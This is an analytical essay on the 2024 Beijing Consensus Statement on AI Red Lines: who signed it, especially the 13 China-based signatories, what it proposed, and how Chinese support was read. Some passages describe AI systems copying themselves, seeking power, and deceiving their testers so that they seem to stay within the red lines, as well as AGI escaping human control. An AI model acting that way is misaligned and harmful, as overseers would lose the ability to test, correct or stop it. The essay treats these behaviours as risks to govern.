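# Who Signed the 2024 Beijing Statement on AI Red Lines, and What the Chinese Signatures Meant

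## What Chinese scientists had said about AI catastrophe before March 2024

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists issued the Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence, known as the Beijing statement. They warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" from AI (quoted in Silicon UK) and proposed limits that no AI system should cross. The Chinese signatures drew notice because they came from some of the country's best-connected scientists and policy advisers, and because it had been unclear for years whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared such fears. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes this earlier uncertainty.

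The scientists met in Beijing at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023. Each meeting ends with a joint statement. IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, in which scholars, scientists and former officials from different countries hold talks in place of their governments. Participants use "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of whole societies, and "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A "red line" is something an AI system should never do, or be able to do, whatever the benefit.

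### One word for safety and security

These ideas can be hard to identify in Chinese sources because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety", which in English usually means protection against accidents, and "security", which usually means protection against deliberate harm. An official who promises to make AI *anquan* may be thinking of a system that escapes its operators, hackers who break into a model, a chatbot that discusses forbidden political subjects, or the country's dependence on American technology.

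Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, translates *anquan* as "safety/security" wherever its meaning is uncertain. One of his examples is a phrase Communist Party leaders had used for years, about making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that the leaders were thinking of national security and sovereign control over the technology, though a foreign reader could easily think they were worried about runaway machines. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed the Beijing statement, led work in 2019 on a set of principles that also included *anquan* and controllability. The wording alone does not show which meaning the drafters intended.

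The early regulations are easier to interpret. In 2021 and 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's main internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. The regulator wanted these evaluations to catch politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find that China's 2023 regulation of generative AI had the same priority, "content security".

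So the word itself is poor evidence. A text is better evidence if it describes the danger of a machine that improves itself, evades its operators or kills people in large numbers.

### A paper and a set of norms, 2021

A paper from Peking University passes that test. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the whole range of intelligent tasks. Two of the seven authors were senior figures. Huang Tiejun, the sixth author, has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory, and later signed the Beijing statement. Gao Wen, the last author, directed another major AI laboratory and, according to Sheehan, is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo,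 the party's top leadership body.

Liu and colleagues traced the danger to models whose workings nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability" of a system with a consciousness of its own. They based their case for catastrophe on the last of these. They argued that an AGI able to redesign itself keeps getting better at doing so, until its abilities far exceed human understanding. People can control such a system while it is weak, but its behaviour in early tests does not show that it will still obey once it is strong. If an "intelligence explosion" came, they wrote, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Their countermeasures included research to make models interpretable, strict constraints on a system's basic values, common technical standards and international cooperation.

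Little in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* was new. Its reference list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete problems in AI safety", all standard works in the Western debate. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts the paper among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI but calls it meandering. For example, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then describes the task as extremely difficult a paragraph later.

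The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a project on AI *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Research on machines escaping human control was thus funded as work on self-reliance, which shows how hard it is to sort Chinese work by its label. The paper also described its concern as unusual, saying that academics and companies in China were paying more attention to the development of AI and less to the need for AGI security. Huang's interest in the subject had been consistent. Logogram traces it to a 2015 article in which he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpasses the human brain, and was on the whole hopeful about the result.

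Similar language appeared in an official document in September 2021, when a government committee published ethical norms for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee in February 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also later signed the Beijing statement. Under the heading of controllability, the committee told everyone who develops or uses AI to ensure that it "is always under human control". Sheehan takes this as the first hint that worries about advanced AI were entering policy discussion.

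It was a faint one. In CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the sentence follows a passage on people's rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it and shut the system down. Most of that passage reads like consumer protection, though someone afraid of losing control would also ask for a right to terminate an AI system "at any time". The committee specified no enforcement or penalties, and it advised people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks.

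### Signatures in 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion of AI catastrophe moved from specialist documents to public appeals. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models larger than GPT-4. Logogram reports that Huang signed it. In June BAAI held a full day of talks on the safety of the most advanced systems, where prominent Chinese computer scientists spoke with Western colleagues.

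The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories at the time. The three Chinese researchers were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

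More people in China signed the extinction statement later, including professors in Beijing and Wuhan. But of the 13 China-based scientists, executives and former officials who would sign the Beijing statement, only Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi appear among the several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displays. The list does not include Xue Lan, Fu Ying or Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Their absence proves little, since people fail to sign open letters for many reasons. It does mean that the extinction statement, which foreign readers often treat as the list of worried scientists, was a poor guide to who in China was worried.

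Yao returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua after thirty years at American universities. He raised AI safety in public talks from about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. In October 2023 he and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others as authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published the following May. Its authors committed themselves to much more than the signatories of the one-sentence statement had. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems and of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", set out the research they thought necessary, and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

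Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts, especially those whose interest in AI safety is recent and thin, speak about it largely to be seen as among the world's far-sighted technologists. It is more sceptical that the warnings were meant to impress foreigners, because the experts it studied, including Huang, mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences. That reasoning applies better to Huang's speeches than to an appeal that a Californian organisation wrote in English. Logogram also observes that Chinese experts seldom contradict settled party policy in public but have considerable room to speak where the leadership is undecided. If so, the warnings of 2023 at least suggest that the party had not yet settled its position on the subject.

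### The meeting near Oxford, October 2023

Before the first IDAIS meeting, Chinese scientists had either signed other people's texts or written for readers in China. Two of them, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting with Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, was by then dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October. In FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the organisers said the purpose was cooperation to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

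Only some of those present signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 names, four of them based in China (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and BAAI's chairman, HongJiang Zhang). The signatories wrote that governments should require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres. They called for clear red lines, with the immediate termination of any system that crossed one and of all its copies, and repeated the demand that leading developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

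In the English version, the signatories "believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the Chinese version, which Tsinghua AIR published on its own website, AI *will* (将) pose an existential risk to all of humanity. A hasty translation could explain the difference, and one character is weak evidence. Still, the warning was not softened for Chinese readers, though one might have expected it to be if the Chinese signatories had wanted credit abroad without attention at home.

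The meeting could not show how widely Chinese scientists shared these concerns. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both worked at Tsinghua, where HongJiang Zhang was a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute. Zeng Yi belonged to the ministry committee that Xue had chaired. All four also signed the Beijing statement, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Including Huang and Xue, at least six of the statement's 13 China-based signatories had already signed or helped to write a text about the dangers of advanced AI.

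### Bletchley and what Beijing stood to gain

The Chinese government acted in the same weeks. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that included ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Xue's committee had used nearly the same words two years earlier, but now they had the party leader's backing. In November Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the Bletchley Declaration there with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models.

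This was the first time China had joined the United States in a declaration of that kind, but Sheehan cautions against reading it as the government's agreement with its scientists. The declaration placed no new requirement on anyone who signed it. Chinese officials had also complained repeatedly that other countries might shut China out of international rule-making on AI. Britain's invitation to China was controversial, and a refusal would have helped those who wanted China kept away. The government therefore had good reason to sign whether or not it feared catastrophe.

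Some signs of interest in safety also appeared outside the small group of public signatories. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese technical research on safety increased, including surveys of methods for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. University groups did most of this work, and the leading Chinese AI companies published relatively little. The government's regulations still dealt mainly with content, and the final version of the 2023 rules on generative AI gave more weight to innovation than the draft had.

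By early 2024, perhaps half a dozen eminent Chinese scientists and advisers had publicly warned of AI catastrophe in plain terms, several of them more than once. It was largely unknown whether the heads of Chinese AI companies agreed with them, or what party leaders meant by "human control". The phrase suited a government that feared losing control of AI or one that wanted firm control over its own technology industry.

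## The Beijing statement of March 2024 and who signed it

The scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 tried to be more exact about what human control of AI would require. BAAI hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and was then a project of FAR.AI, an American research non-profit. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says that the scientists spent the first day discussing technical and policy questions at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel, and ended it by agreeing on a text. The next day they presented it to Chinese officials and company heads.

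Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) reports that more than 30 experts attended, with Bengio and BAAI's HongJiang Zhang as co-chairs. The institute's English page calls the meeting the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue", although the organisers translate the same word, *anquan*, as "safety". Both accounts list Hinton among the participants, but neither specifies whether he travelled to Beijing or joined by video.

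### What the signatories endorsed

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that unsafe development, deployment or use of AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It gives no probability, so someone who thought such a disaster unlikely could still sign in good conscience. It names two sources of danger, misuse and loss of control, and says that both could grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. "Our lifetimes" is a similar timescale to "the coming decades" in the earlier Oxford statement, though taken literally it would be much shorter for Yao, who was 77.

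They then proposed five red lines and said they would add to the list at later meetings:

- No AI system should have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- No AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
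- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- No AI system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could copy itself would cross the first even if it never tried. The line on power covers only what a system does. Read literally, "approval and assistance" means that a person's permission is not enough, so a system that could build its successor alone after a person approved it would still cross the copying line. The cyberattack line is looser, because a model that helps a human hacker is not acting autonomously and so does not cross it.

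The deception line is narrower than its title suggests, so a chatbot that lies to customers does not cross it. The line is meant to protect the tests for the other four lines, since a test is worthless if the model can fool the tester. The signatories did not define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", and they knew the work was unfinished. They asked for ways to turn the lines into practical tests before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them.

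Most of these dangers already appeared in an official Chinese document. On 29 February, less than two weeks before the meeting, the national standards committee TC260 finalised a security standard for generative AI. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, the standard mentions deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but contains no concrete measures against them. Premier Li Qiang had also spoken of red lines for AI at Davos in January. The Chinese signatories were therefore using terms that were already acceptable in official settings, but they wanted governments to go well beyond existing policy in addressing the risks.

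The signatories asked governments to introduce registration "immediately" for models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. China already had a register of generative AI products. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts at least 117 registered since August 2023, including products from Zhipu and ByteDance, both of which had staff among the signatories. But that register covered services, and the *anquan* checks for it dealt mostly with content. The signatories wanted governments to know about the training itself, and to be able to stop a dangerous model from being distributed or operated.

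The signatories' most radical proposal was to make access to global markets depend on international audits of each country's domestic rules, which would have to meet a common global standard. The audits would also apply indirectly to companies' models. Both Beijing and Washington would have to let outsiders judge their domestic law. The signatories also wanted broad access to the benefits of AI and multilateral institutions with enforcement powers.

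Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In 2024 nobody could supply such a proof for a large language model, so in practice developers would have had to rely on tests.

Finally, the signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At least two of them, Ya-Qin Zhang and HongJiang Zhang, had backed lower figures elsewhere. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that both supported a minimum share of company staff or funding for safety, and that the figures they and the investor Kai-Fu Lee gave ranged from 10% to 20%. Some people evidently signed the statement without agreeing with every number in it. The signatories also made no commitments of their own. Zhang Peng, who ran Zhipu, endorsed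 the one-third share as a general demand but did not commit his company to it.

### The Chinese wording

The organisers display two sentences of the Chinese version beside the English on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They contain the comparison with the Cold War, when scientists and governments helped to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe". The Chinese text uses *zainan* (灾难) for "catastrophe", both for nuclear war and for what AI might bring. *Zainan* is the ordinary word for a disaster and can mean a flood, but beside "thermonuclear" it clearly means something much larger. The translators also kept the hedge *keneng* (可能, "may"), where the Chinese text from Oxford had "will". They translated "coordinate" as *hezuo* (合作, "cooperate"), a common word in Chinese diplomatic writing. Neither sentence contains an equivalent of "existential", so only the milder term in "catastrophic or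 even existential" can be compared.

A later Chinese summary was milder than the original. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the state-run news site Huanqiu, described the "Beijing consensus" as a call to put a *jinguzhou* on AI to prevent its abuse. A *jinguzhou* is the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in the novel *Journey to the West*. The signatories had named both abuse and loss of control, but Gu did not mention loss of control in connection with Beijing.

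### The 24 names

IDAIS's list for the event has 24 names. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* marks 25 people as Beijing signatories, adding Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum. The shorter list is probably right, because FAR.AI also marks McGurk as an Oxford signatory, bringing its total for that meeting to 20, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI listed 19 at the time. On either count, 13 of the Beijing signatories were based in China.

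Some of the titles on the organisers' page are later ones, such as Hinton's Nobel Prize and Gillian Hadfield's chair at Johns Hopkins University. In March 2024 the signatories held these posts:

| Group | Signatory | Post in March 2024 | Signed at Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars in China | Andrew Yao | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua University | Yes |
| | Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | Yes |
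| | Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College and Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | No |
| | Zeng Yi | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| | Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | No |
| BAAI | HongJiang Zhang | Founding chairman; chair of the academic advisory committee | Yes |
| | Huang Tiejun | Chairman; professor, Peking University | No |
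| | Wang Zhongyuan | Director | No |
| Business in China | Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | No |
| | Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | No |
| | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | No |
| | Edward Tian (Tian Suning) | Chairman, China Broadband Capital | No |
| Former diplomat, China | Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | No |
| Scholars in North America | Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto | No |
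| | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Yes |
| | Gillian Hadfield | Professor, University of Toronto | Yes |
| | Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| | Dawn Song | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Yes |
| Scholars in Britain | Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | No |
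| | Toby Ord | Senior researcher, University of Oxford | No |
| Scholar in Singapore | Kwok-Yan Lam | Professor, Nanyang Technological University; head of the Digital Trust Centre | No |
| Organisers | Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR.AI | Yes |
| | Fynn Heide | Executive director, Safe AI Forum | Yes |

Four of the 19 signatories at Oxford were based in China. In Beijing, 13 were, a majority, and nine of them had not signed the first statement. The nine included a diplomat, a leading policy adviser, the serving heads of BAAI, and people from companies that build or sell AI. The number rose partly because the meeting was in their own city. Two of the nine, Huang and Wang, also ran the laboratory that hosted it.

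Yao had the highest scientific standing on the Chinese side. He won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, including pseudorandom numbers and cryptography. At Tsinghua he founded an undergraduate programme known as the Yao Class, whose graduates work throughout Chinese AI. His support for the statement came from a theorist whose reputation did not depend on whether large language models succeeded or failed.

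Ya-Qin Zhang spent most of his career in companies. He ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and later worked at Baidu. The Beijing text was at least the third statement on AI risk he had signed in ten months. His institute publicized his signature, naming him in the headline of its report alongside Hinton and Bengio.

Xue Lan studies how governments manage technology, and he worried more about institutions than about machines. On 24 March, two weeks after the meeting, he and Ya-Qin Zhang sat on a panel at the China Development Forum, an annual conference for foreign executives and Chinese officials organised by a State Council research centre. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) summarises his remarks. He said that regulation moves more slowly than the technology, that companies do not know what officials care about most, and that officials do not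 know what risks the technology may bring. He said the two sides sometimes share a "common ignorance". He also argued that no country, organisation or company could solve the problem alone. According to the same summary, Xue said that preventing AI risks costs far more than the harm AI might do. That is hard to reconcile with a warning about existential risk and may be a note-taker's error.

Fu Ying was China's ambassador in London, then a vice foreign minister, and later chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee. The organisers' page lists a post for every Beijing signatory except her. She brought no technical expertise, but she knew how Chinese diplomats would read a proposal for international audits and enforcement. Because she no longer spoke for the ministry, she had more freedom than a serving official, though a retired diplomat of her rank would probably still have considered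 how former colleagues would take her signature.

She is also the only clear "former official" among the 13, though people sometimes use the phrase in the plural. Xue had chaired a ministry's expert committee and advised the government, but as a professor. Edward Tian once ran China Netcom, a state-controlled telephone company, which made him a state executive, not a government official. The roles of scholar and adviser also overlap. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) appeared that May, and Tsinghua's note on the paper introduced Yao as chair of the academic committee of Xue's governance institute and Ya-Qin Zhang as a member. Three of the best-known Chinese signatories thus belonged to one policy institute at one university, so their signatures were less independent than their separate titles suggest.

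Zeng Yi sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and on 1 March the Beijing city government announced an expert committee on AI strategy that included him. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* (2024) notes that Zeng was the only committee member who had by then publicly expressed major concern about the most advanced systems. The committee also included a representative of Zhipu. Yang Yaodong, much younger than the other scholars, was the alignment specialist among them. His group at Peking University works on the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

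The three BAAI signatories had access to people in power at the time. Premier Li visited their laboratory on 13 March, two days after the meeting ended. *The State of AI Safety in China* found only a brief reference to safety in the public material on the visit, on a slide BAAI had prepared for him.

The four business signatures differ in weight as evidence of what Chinese companies thought. Zhang Peng's is the strongest, because he was chief executive of a leading developer of large models. Li Hang signed in a personal capacity, as Concordia AI points out, so his signature is weak evidence of ByteDance's position, although a ByteDance team was among the 11 Chinese groups that Concordia AI considered most active in safety research. Tian Tian led RealAI, which specialises in AI security and so had a commercial interest in the subject. Its researchers had worked with a Tsinghua group on how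 manipulated images can fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Edward Tian was an investor.

Seven of the 11 foreign signatories had also signed the Oxford statement. Hinton was the most important addition. He and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern neural networks, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Song is a leading researcher on computer security. Hadfield and Trager study law and international politics. Ord, a philosopher, wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Lam, whose centre became Singapore's AI safety institute a few months later, was the only signatory based outside China and the West. Gleave's and Heide's organisations had arranged the statement.

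### Who did not sign

No serving Chinese official signed, although officials heard the proposal on the second day. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, also attended that day but is not listed as a signatory. More than 30 people took part and 24 signed, so at least half a dozen participants did not sign. They may have disagreed, lacked their employers' permission, or come only to observe.

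The largest Chinese technology companies were missing too. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu signed, nor did anyone from DeepSeek, then a little-known developer. *The State of AI Safety in China* records that Alibaba and Tencent had both published reports that winter discussing the safety of advanced models at length, so ignorance of the subject does not explain their absence.

Some scientists who were worried about AI did not sign. Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 Peking University paper, warned in two articles for party newspapers in late 2023 that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Those articles probably reached more officials than the Beijing statement did, and anyone who judged Chinese concern by the 13 signatures would miss him.

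*Chinese AISI Counterparts* names five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign AI safety institutes. Leaders of two of them, BAAI and Xue's institute, signed in Beijing. No signatory is listed with a post at the other three, which would have to put red lines into practice. TC260 writes the standards, the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds and tests models, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank, evaluates them.

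No employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta signed. The foreign signatories were academics and the heads of two non-profits, so the only signatories who worked for developers of large models were Chinese.

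## What the Chinese signatures were taken to mean, March 2024 to June 2025

The first press report of the Beijing statement, the Financial Times's *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* (2024), appeared about a week after the meeting and focused more on the Chinese officials who attended than on the Chinese signatories. It described the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement" for the dialogue and its outcomes. It named no officials or ministries, and Yao was the only Chinese signatory it mentioned.

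The organisers went a little further in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, writing that officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement and that the second day's discussion was mostly about the need for international cooperation. Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times later wrote that the scientists had "briefed senior Chinese government officials".

Officials attended, and they were probably senior. But none of the three accounts gives a name, a ministry or a quotation, so readers cannot tell whether the officials spoke for anyone but themselves or which part of the text they liked. An official could warmly support international cooperation, a standard Chinese position, without accepting foreign audits of Chinese law. The scientists had finished the text the day before, and the organisers had an interest in reporting a good reception.

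The Financial Times was drawing an inference, and a narrower, safer one is that the Chinese government permitted the meeting. A state-backed laboratory could hardly have brought foreign scientists and senior officials together in the capital to discuss existential risk if the government had objected. In a comment on *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, the technology site Slashdot's summary of the newspaper's report, one reader objected that the officials' presence meant only "we're watching", as the American and Soviet governments had watched when their physicists talked during the Cold War.

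On 24 March, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, who had represented China at Bletchley Park, gave a speech on AI governance at the China Development Forum. He said that AI might threaten humanity's common interests, and he repeated the principles of Xi's 2023 initiative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* found no new official position in the speech. Concordia AI thought the Beijing statement could give governments a foundation for agreeing on their own red lines, which is a weaker claim than saying that the Chinese government had endorsed it.

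### Professors and policy

Sheehan gives a different reason for taking the signatures seriously. He argues that senior scientists and academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. American technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Chinese executives are less willing and less able to do so, while academics make up most of the Chinese government's advisory bodies and advise officials on new policies. If he is right, the signatures of Yao and Xue were a better guide to where Chinese policy might go than the signature of Zhang Peng, whose company would have to follow the rules.

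Sheehan told Alex Colville, in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), that officials had definitely consulted professors from Peking University and Tsinghua on China's AI regulations. Yao's access to the leadership is less certain. Sheehan called him one of the computer scientists the government listens to most, but added that outsiders have to infer whether his warnings reach the top leaders. In June 2024 President Xi sent Yao a public letter, but Sheehan described it as congratulations on 20 years of work in China, so it does not establish that Xi shares Yao's fears.

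By June 2025 the Politburo had held two study sessions on AI, one in 2018 and one in April 2025. Gao Wen taught the first and Zheng Nanning taught the second, and neither signed the Beijing statement. Zheng is a computer vision expert from Xi'an who had rarely discussed large models in public, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

The government's advisers also disagree. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) describes a clique of elite scientists, Yao the most prominent among them, who opposed a camp that wanted faster development. That camp included Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed AGI programme and has compared the importance of AI to that of Mao's drive for long-range nuclear weapons. Academics may well have more influence than executives in Beijing, but that doesn't show which academics the government will follow.

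The government also influences academics. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials and universities align their research priorities with national objectives. A Tsinghua dean can bring an idea to the government more easily than an American professor can, but he also has more reason to choose ideas the government will accept.

### Conviction, standing and a seat at the table

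The simplest reading of the signatures is that the signatories meant what they signed. Two of them gave similar warnings to Chinese audiences in the same month, which is hard to explain as a performance for foreigners. On 19 March Xue told *China Newsweek*, a state-run magazine, that fear of losing control of AI gave countries an obvious common interest. He proposed global "bottom lines" similar to the international safety rules for civil aviation. In a round-table discussion that a Chinese media platform published a week later, HongJiang Zhang said that AI could lead to human extinction, and that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their development budgets on safety. Concordia AI judged these remarks probably the strongest that either man had made in public.

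BAAI does less well on spending, which is a harder test. Its chairman, Huang, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, while doubting that this was realistic. Yet Logogram finds that BAAI, which supplied three of the signatories, has not been a major producer of safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen did not sign, supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Huang may be sincere and still unable or unwilling to shift funding to safety, but in either case his signature was a poor guide to what his laboratory did.

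Some signers may also have wanted standing among the world's leading scientists, a motive that Logogram suspects in experts who are new to the subject. This explanation fits Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance best, since Concordia AI found that neither had expressed major concern about advanced AI before. It fits Huang poorly, given his long record, and Yao did not need the recognition. A signer could value being associated with Hinton and Bengio and still believe the statement.

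The Chinese government had its own reason to welcome the dialogue. It wanted a seat in international rule-making, which had helped bring it to Bletchley, and the dialogue put China at the centre of the scientific discussion while the government gave up almost nothing. This explains why the state allowed the dialogue much better than why 13 people signed the resulting statement, and no account of the meeting suggests that officials asked them to sign.

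Political limits in China make these motives harder to separate. Experts there seldom contradict settled party policy, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. Logogram adds that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they were told to, so agreement with an official slogan is weak evidence too. Human control of AI was such a slogan by March 2024, and the signatories took no great risk in supporting it.

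Their call for international audits is better evidence of conviction, since the government had offered nothing like it. So is the open disagreement among Chinese scientists, who would have agreed with each other if they had been reading from a script. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan reports, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Later that month, however, party leaders themselves called for oversight of AI safety, so an expert's warning is weaker evidence of conviction if it first came in 2025, after the leadership's, than if it came in 2021.

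### The case that "safety" means something else

Colville is more sceptical than Sheehan. In a 2025 essay for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, he argued that Western researchers were imagining a convergence between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. He said those who saw one included Sheehan, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

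His best evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", the first of which is violating "core socialist values". They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One of the bodies that drafted the standards had also helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

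Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and also praised the government's work.

The experiment was small, with only a few questions put to three chatbots, but the standards are solid evidence of what the regulator enforces. They are weaker evidence about the Beijing statement, because its signatories described machines that copy themselves and deceive the people who test them, rather than relying on the ambiguous word *anquan*. Sheehan acknowledged the censorship in his interview with Colville, saying that the regulator was still constantly testing models and revising what counted as unacceptable content. But he claims that some scientists and party documents had begun to use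 "AI safety" for large-scale accidents as well.

The two views are therefore compatible. Zhipu's chief executive could sign a statement about runaway AI in good faith while the company's legal duties on *anquan* began with politics. But his signature did not describe how Zhipu tested its models in 2024.

### July 2024: Yao's warning and the Third Plenum

In early July 2024 Yao gave his bluntest warning yet, at the opening of the Shanghai conference. He compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, as quoted by Singer and colleagues. The prediction was conditional, but he said there was "absolutely no question about it". The setting both strengthens and weakens his remarks as evidence. The conference is China's most prominent AI event, so Yao was speaking publicly in China, not just privately to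 foreigners. But Sheehan, who spoke on a panel there, told Colville that the organisers wanted foreign visitors to see China as open and responsible.

From 15 to 18 July the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following years. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the resulting decision. In one, the leaders called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan told Colville it was the first direct reference to AI safety, meaning public safety, in such a high-level document.

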